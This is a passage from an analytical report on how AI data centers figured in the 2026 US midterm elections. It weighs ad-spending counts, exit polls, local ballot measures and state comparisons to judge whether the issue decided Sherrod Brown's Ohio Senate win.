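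The published figures can't be added together to get the industry's total spending. Build American AI's $50 million was cash on hand, and the $75 million that Leading the Future had raised was for federal elections in general. Opposition grew by 9 points between July and October in POLITICO's polling, despite the companies' spending on persuasion. The advertising may have slowed that rise, which could be tested fairly by comparing places that saw the campaign with similar places that did not.

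### How many advertisements, and when

Estimates of spending on ads about data centers range from $3 million to $173 million because trackers counted different things. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported the lowest figure, which came from the political strategy firm Absecon Group's count of digital ads.

| Source | What it counts | Period in 2026 | Total | Democrats | Republicans |
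|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood | Campaigns' ads on Meta and Google platforms | To September | $3.26 million | 342 campaigns | 236 campaigns |
| AdImpact | Broadcast ads with data centers as a main theme | To late August | $7.6 million | 73% of spending | 26% of spending |
| MPR News | Ads that mention data centers, for governor, House and Senate | January to August | Over $45 million | $21 million | $22 million |
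| Otterbein and Thompson | General election ads about data centers | To 31 October | $173 million | $140 million | $28 million |

Different counting methods help explain the gap between the two August totals. AdImpact labels each ad with up to three issues, so a passing mention of data centers may not count, and its $7.6 million total covers only broadcast television. NPR's analysis, carried by MPR News, used AdImpact's data but counted any ad that mentioned data centers.

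NPR found that the two parties had spent almost the same amount by August. These totals are a poor guide to the November campaign, because more than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where Republicans were competing for the nomination for governor. Six advertisements there attacked Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones, who lost the June runoff. Outside Georgia, Democrats had spent nearly twice as much as Republicans. They had also run 127 different advertisements to the Republicans' 67. In the general election, Democrats accounted for about 81% of the spending.

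Of the 685 campaigns in Absecon's count that took a clear position on data centers, 636 criticized them or wanted more regulation, and only 10 defended them. (The party figures in the table probably cover only the critics, because together with 58 independent and other campaigns they add up to 636, not the full 717.) AdImpact told Axios that it could not identify a single overtly positive commercial about data centers in the general election, although in August it had described one in Texas from the Infrastructure Alliance of Texas. AdImpact may have excluded that commercial as an issue advertisement, or it may have run too early to count.

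The number of advertisements mentioning data centers grew quickly over the summer. NPR counted only a handful in January, 62 in June, more than 110 in July and about 164 in August. These monthly counts add up to more than the total number of different advertisements, so NPR probably counted the same advertisement again in each month it ran. On broadcast television, AdImpact found 42 new data center advertisements in the first half of the year and 55 more in July and August.

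Even so, data centers were a minor theme nationally. In late August they ranked 43rd of the 78 issues AdImpact tracks and accounted for 0.25% of spending. Cost of living and taxes were the most common issues in congressional advertisements in September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on data center advertisements during the whole general election, much less than the $463 million the two sides spent on all Senate advertising in the two weeks to 11 October.

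Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania accounted for about $95 million, more than half of the money, so a national average understates how often voters in Ohio heard about the subject. Texas came fifth with over $11 million. One state legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs, where residents had fought a planned cluster of data centers, drew more than $4 million, split about evenly between the parties.

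Candidates showed no sign of dropping the theme in the fall. Even if all of the $45 million that NPR counted by August went to the general election, the total by 31 October was $128 million higher. Otterbein and Thompson's total included state legislative races and NPR's did not, but those races are unlikely to explain most of the difference. The Democrats' $28 million in Ohio is more than five times what NPR had found for all U.S. Senate races by the end of August. Some of it went to other Ohio races, but Brown and his allies probably spent heavily on the issue after Labor Day.

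Neither total is divided by month, so campaigns could have spent most of the money in September and turned to other subjects in October. But on 19 October, two weeks before the election, Gearino still described data centers as looming large in the Ohio race, which makes it unlikely that candidates there dropped the issue early. A monthly count of how often each advertisement aired, like the one AdImpact published for July and August, would show whether Brown kept up the attack until the election.

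## What the November 2026 results show

### Brown's win and the national landslide

When CNN called the Ohio Senate race on the night of 3 November, Brown led Husted by 48.5% to 46.6% with 88% of the vote counted, according to Stevenson's *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (2026). The full count widened his lead to 5.3 points, with 2,354,302 votes (50.2%) for Brown and 2,104,029 (44.9%) for Husted. Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, certified the results on 4 December, according to The VW Independent's *Election results officially certified by Secretary of State* (2026), although county boards still had to audit them by hand-counting paper ballots.

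Brown's margin falls between the "dead heat" the NRSC described in August and the 8-point lead Fox News found that month. He won even though Republicans spent more than $200 million on advertising to defend the seat (Lotz, 2026, *Democrats flip Ohio Senate seat with Sherrod Brown comeback win*).

Brown beat Husted by about 250,000 votes. A voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so the data center issue decided the race only if it moved at least 125,000 people, or about one voter in 37, from Husted to Brown. If it had only led Husted's supporters to stay home, twice as many would have had to do so.

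Democrats also won in many places where data centers were a minor theme. They gained nine Senate seats, eight of them in states that Trump had carried in 2024, giving them a 56 to 44 majority that includes two independents. Three days after the election, Aronoff's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026) put the party's House total at 259 and called the result its biggest congressional landslide in half a century. Democratic candidates who took a hard line on data centers ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

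In Ohio, Amy Acton beat Vivek Ramaswamy for governor by nearly 8 points (Kasler, 2026, *2026 election in Ohio delivered close races, surprise endings and historic results*). Democrats also won every other statewide executive office except auditor. Two of the offices they won, treasurer and secretary of state, have little to do with data centers.

When a party wins almost everywhere, almost any theme its candidates used will seem to have worked. The surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district, which Aronoff cites as a sign that data centers mattered, is weak evidence because there were so many surprises that year.

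Trump's unpopularity is a simpler explanation for the Ohio result. David Niven, the University of Cincinnati political scientist who had called attacks on data centers a political winner, told Stevenson before the election that "the biggest factor right now is that Trump's popularity has plummeted." In CNN's exit poll of Ohio voters, 57% disapproved of Trump, and 85% of them voted for Brown. Data centers could still have affected the result, since some voters may have disapproved of Trump partly because of their bills.

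In the same exit poll, people who had voted for Trump in 2024 made up 49% of the electorate, and 10% of them backed Brown. That is roughly 230,000 people who may have switched to him, more than enough to decide the race. But Brown also ran well ahead of his party's presidential candidate in 2024, so some of them had probably already voted for him that year, before any advertisements about data centers ran.

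### How much weight voters gave the issue

AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters nationally, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Alex Lundry, who built an online tracker of local data center votes, collected figures from several surveys in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). He reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23% called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major one. Other questions produced much lower numbers.

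| Survey | What it asked about data centers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How big a factor in the vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major |
| AP Voter Poll | How big a factor in the vote | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions influenced the vote | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Whether they influenced the vote at all, then how much | 33% influenced |
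| TrueDot, whole sample | Most important issue in the vote | 3% |
| NBC poll, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |

About a quarter of voters chose "crucial" in both the NBC and AP results, so the two agree more closely than they seem to. NBC's 56% also includes everyone who chose "major", and respondents could give that answer for every issue. In NBC's exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, compared with 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran, 73% for immigration enforcement and 56% for data centers, the lowest of the five. These shares add up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major.

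TrueDot's experiment measures the effect of wording directly. The company surveyed 1,952 registered voters, with results dated 29 October, and randomly split them in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. It first gave the other half the chance to say that data centers had not influenced their vote at all, and the share reporting an influence was 24 points lower in that half. With about 976 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 or 5 points.

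OpenAI paid for the survey and would benefit if politicians thought the issue unimportant. This is more reason to doubt TrueDot's choice of questions than the gap between the two halves of the sample, because random assignment made the halves alike. Neither wording gives the true figure. A question that assumes some influence encourages people to report it, while one that offers an easy "no" may lead others to leave out a small but real influence.

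Whether data centers could plausibly have decided the Ohio race depends on the measure used. If 3% of the state's voters, or about 140,000 people, considered data centers the most important issue, nearly nine in ten of them would have had to switch from Husted because of it. This is very unlikely, because Democrats object most to data centers and would have voted for Brown anyway. If the issue influenced 33% of voters, or 1.5 million people, only one in 12 would have had to switch. Both shares are national, and Ohioans saw far more advertising on the subject than most Americans, so Ohio's shares may have been higher.

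Questions about the top issue also miss part of the concern, since they make people choose between data centers and the cost of living. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centers, 23% named higher electricity bills, ahead of harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15% each and water use at 13%. Someone who blames a data center for a high bill can reasonably answer "cost of living". The libertarian magazine Reason makes this argument to defend its view that the midterms were a "data center election". The argument is a fair objection to the 3% figure, but it doesn't justify counting everyone who named the cost of living toward data centers, since many of them were probably thinking of groceries or rent.

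Lundry interprets the same overlap differently, calling the midterms an affordability election in which data centers were the part that voters "could see, point to, and vote against." TrueDot found some support for another explanation, that voters felt politicians weren't listening. 28% said this feeling affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the facilities themselves.

### Opposition that crosses party lines

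People can strongly oppose data centers without changing how they vote. Lundry reports that 76% of voters in the CBS exit poll opposed a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. NBC also reported 76%, but the networks have usually shared one exit poll, so this is probably the same result. In the AP Voter Poll, a separate survey, about three-quarters were opposed.

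Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, and CBS News concluded from this that the opposition benefited the party. The same pattern would appear even if the issue had changed no votes. In an electorate of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans who all vote for their own party, about 44 of the Democrats and 31 of the Republicans would oppose a local data center at CBS's rates, so 58% of opponents would vote Democratic. CBS News also reports that Republicans who objected to data centers mostly voted Republican, which suggests that party loyalty usually outweighed the objection.

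Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters in a Hart Research poll for Climate Power, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026). Climate Power had urged the party to campaign on the subject and had an interest in showing that its advice worked. A lead on an issue also doesn't measure how much that issue matters, and people who have just voted for a party tend to prefer it on most subjects. The result would be more useful alongside the party's advantage on other issues, such as health care or crime. If Democrats led by 20 points on those too, the 21 points would mostly reflect their general popularity.

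### The local ballot measures

Dozens of towns and counties voted directly on data centers. The day after the election, Reason counted 41 measures and reported that the side against data centers won all but two. Four days later, Lundry published a count of 47 measures in 10 states, of which the side favoring restrictions won 46. He included nine measures whose ballot language does not mention data centers, which may explain part of the difference. Ohio had 21 of the 47 measures.

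Across all the measures in Lundry's count, about 260,000 people voted and 73% of them chose restriction. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents had petitioned for votes on four rezonings covering about 546 acres. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart during the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted to overturn each one. In Ashville, where the dispute had already reached the Ohio Supreme Court, about 80% rejected the village's agreement with EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant.

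Support for restriction depended on what the measure asked:

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Required a bond before a tax break (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory votes on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
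| Rules on procedure that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The restricting side lost only once, in the last group. In Harwood, North Dakota, about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Sprigg Township, Ohio, adopted zoning by only 53% to 47%, even though the township otherwise had no way to influence a data center proposed for a former power plant. Rural voters may dislike zoning for other reasons, so these results don't necessarily show weaker opposition to data centers.

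The measures confirm that people who dislike data centers will vote against them, including people who would never attend a council meeting. The results are less useful as a guide to the whole country, because a measure usually reached the ballot where residents or officials already considered data centers a problem, and the 260,000 voters were less than half a percent of the 64 million who voted in Senate races.

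The local results are also weak evidence about elections between candidates. A Republican in Ashville could reject the EdgeConneX deal and still vote for Husted on the same ballot, but voting against Husted over his record on data centers also meant voting for a Democratic Senate. The issue could therefore have produced huge majorities on the local measures but had only a small effect on the Senate race. Precinct results could provide a better test by showing whether Husted lost more ground since 2024 in the Ohio communities with a measure than in similar places nearby.

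### Whether the issue helped candidates who used it

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used the magazine's ratings of every member of Congress, which ranged from AI skeptic to AI booster. It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were boosters. This is weak evidence without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If 85% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 13 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if their position on AI had no effect on the vote.

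Newsweek also writes that two of the five defeated Republican Senate incumbents, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. It may have counted Darline Graham of South Carolina as a third, whom it describes as the biggest recipient of donations from AI boosters. One of the two it names as senators, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for an open Senate seat.

Graham lost by 4.5 points in a state where Democrats had not won a Senate race since 1998. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had attacked her as "Data Center Darline." But Democrats also won in Mississippi for the first time since 1982 and in Kansas for the first time since 1932, so an upset of this size was possible without a nickname about data centers.

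The evidence that the message failed is also thin. Reason reports that operatives from both parties told the New York Post just before the election that attacks on data centers were performing poorly with voters. The operatives had access to private polling, but nobody outside the campaigns can check it. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, draws the opposite conclusion in *The AI Election* (2026). It identified 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding the industry accountable, and argues that so many campaigns wouldn't have paid for them unless their own tests had shown that the message worked. But as the NRSC's polling illustrates, a message that tests well won't necessarily affect votes.

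The most direct evidence against the message is an analysis that Dave Vorland posted on X on 4 November. According to Reason, it found that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason doesn't explain how Vorland chose the races, how much advertising counted as featuring the subject, or whether "worse" means a lower share of the vote or a smaller gain since 2024. Without those details, the finding is weak evidence, because candidates did not choose their themes at random.

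An example with invented numbers shows how the comparison could mislead. Suppose that, without advertisements about data centers, Democrats would win ten easy races by 15 points each and tie in ten hard ones, and that the advertisements add 2 points wherever a candidate runs them. Two candidates in easy races and eight in hard races run them. Those ten win by an average of 5 points, while the other ten win by an average of 12. The candidates who advertise do 7 points worse because most of them are in hard races, even though the advertisements helped each of them.

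Something like this probably happened in 2026. Tech Oversight found the theme in some of the most competitive races, and more than half of the spending on data center advertisements went to Ohio and three swing states. An analyst could reduce the problem by comparing each candidate's result with what past elections and the state's other races would predict. Even then, Republicans may have spent more in the same races, which would make the Democrats' advertisements look less effective than they were.

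Another explanation, from Reason, is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so Democrats could no longer stand out by attacking them. That could explain why the advertisements made no difference, but not why candidates who ran them would do worse.

### Ohio and similar states

If Brown's attack on data centers won many votes, Ohio should have moved toward the Democrats more than similar states where the issue was less prominent. Six states that Trump won by 10 to 17 points in 2024 held Senate elections in 2026. The table compares Trump's margin in each state with the Democrat's margin in the Senate race.

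| State | Trump's margin, 2024 | Democrat's margin, 2026 | Swing to the Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 11.2 | 5.3 | 16.5 |
| Alaska | 13.1 | 4.4 | 17.5 |
| Florida | 13.1 | −2.9 | 10.2 |
| Iowa | 13.2 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Kansas | 16.1 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Texas | 13.7 | 12.1 | 25.8 |

Advertising spending is a rough measure of how central data centers were. Otterbein and Thompson reported that Ohio was among the four states with the most spending and that Texas was fifth, with over $11 million. The other 45 states averaged roughly $1.5 million each, for a total of about $67 million. Without Texas, the comparison states swung by an average of 16.7 points, almost exactly the same as Ohio.

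The comparison gives no sign that data centers won Brown extra votes, but it can't rule that out. The swings in the four states differ by as much as 11 points because of candidates and local issues, which could hide an effect as large as Brown's whole margin. Airtime is also cheaper in Alaska and Kansas than in Ohio, so data centers may have been more prominent there than the spending totals suggest. If national news about the issue helped Democrats everywhere, the comparison wouldn't capture that part of the effect.

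Brown's 2024 result complicates the comparison. He lost by only 3.6 points while Trump won Ohio by 11.2, so he started from a better position than a typical Democrat. Ohio swung about 9 points toward him from that result. The national swing toward Democrats was about 10 points, from Trump's 1.5-point win in 2024 to a Democratic lead of nearly 9 in the final polling averages for Congress. On this measure, too, Brown gained about as much as the national mood would predict. But he no longer had the advantages of a sitting senator and faced an unusually expensive campaign, so he might have gained less without the data center attack.

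The race for governor is another useful check because the same Ohioans voted in it on the same day. Ramaswamy promised to halt new data centers, a much harder line than Husted took, but lost by more. Ramaswamy had other weaknesses, and Acton may have been a stronger candidate than Brown. Still, if data centers had been what hurt Husted most, he would probably have done worse than a Republican who had turned against them.

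Michigan also had heavy advertising about data centers. Abdul El-Sayed won its open Senate seat by about 7 points after Trump had carried the state by 1.4, a swing of 8.5. The three other states with open Senate seats that were decided by less than 5 points in 2024 were Minnesota, New Hampshire and North Carolina, which swung by about 6, 11 and 23 points. Michigan's swing was within that range and below their average. El-Sayed's opponent had also endorsed a moratorium, so the issue was less likely to help El-Sayed than it was to help Brown.

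Polls conflict on whether the race shifted after Brown began his attack in July. New York Times/Siena surveys showed Husted ahead by 3 points in June, then Brown ahead by 3 at the start of October and by 5 in the final week. In Fox News surveys of registered voters, Brown led by 8 points in June and August and by 7 in October. The shift in the New York Times/Siena surveys could be real, but it could also be due to chance, because a lead measured among 600 or 700 people has a margin of error of about 9 points.

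It is also hard to tell from county results whether data centers changed votes. Brown ran an advertisement about a huge data center in Wood County, in northwest Ohio, and he won the county after losing it in 2024. But a 9-point swing across the state would flip any county he had lost by less than that, with or without a data center. Zuckerman and Tobias (2026), in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election*, wrote that affordability and data center expansion "played heavily" in the campaign. That describes what the candidates talked about and doesn't establish that either issue changed votes.

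### Whether politicians turned away

The NRSC had predicted that if Husted lost and data centers were blamed, politicians would avoid the next project. Both conditions were largely met within days. Newsweek and Reason published articles blaming data centers for Republican losses, and Lotz linked Brown's victory to the memo. Politicians respond to what they believe made someone lose a seat, so the prediction could come true even if data centers changed few votes.

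Much of the retreat came before the election, however. Greg Abbott, Mike Rogers and Ramaswamy all called for some kind of halt in August, before anyone knew whether Husted would lose. Texas and Ohio would each have elected a governor committed to restrictions whichever party won. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott in Texas, had promised to halt new approvals, and both candidates for governor in Ohio had promised to stop new projects on certain terms.

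The winners' promises will not be tested until they take office in January 2027. Technology analysts expect Democratic victories in several governors' races to slow construction, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026). The forecast is reasonable because governors can influence permits and tax breaks, but companies with signed agreements may be hard to stop. In Ohio, the largest companies hold tax contracts that run until at least the 2050s.

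In late November, after the election, Ohio's legislators were considering bills that would have reduced or ended the sales tax exemption for new data centers. They mainly debated how much help companies should get, rather than refusing to involve themselves with data center projects.

The federal government had done less. Husted's Ratepayer Protection Act had not passed by the time he lost, and the new Congress would not meet until January. Federal energy regulators were still working out who should pay for grid upgrades. Reason had described Trump, who remained in office, as perhaps the only national politician with anything positive to say about data centers.

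The election's clearest immediate effect on companies' plans came from the local measures. Ashville's voters overturned an agreement that EdgeConneX had reached with the village, and voters in Alhambra, California, a city of 80,000, voted 83% to 17% to make the city's ban harder to reverse. These decisions don't depend on how politicians interpret Husted's defeat, but they affect only the places that voted, and a developer that loses in one town can look for a site in another.

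Investors appear to have reacted too. A CBS News video report linked a steep fall in the stock market to Americans' rebuke of data centers. The link is plausible because fewer data centers would mean fewer sales for chip makers and builders. But the election also gave the president's opponents control of both houses of Congress, which could unsettle investors for many other reasons. Comparing the shares of companies that depend on new data centers with the rest of the market, from just before the results to just after, would help separate the two explanations.
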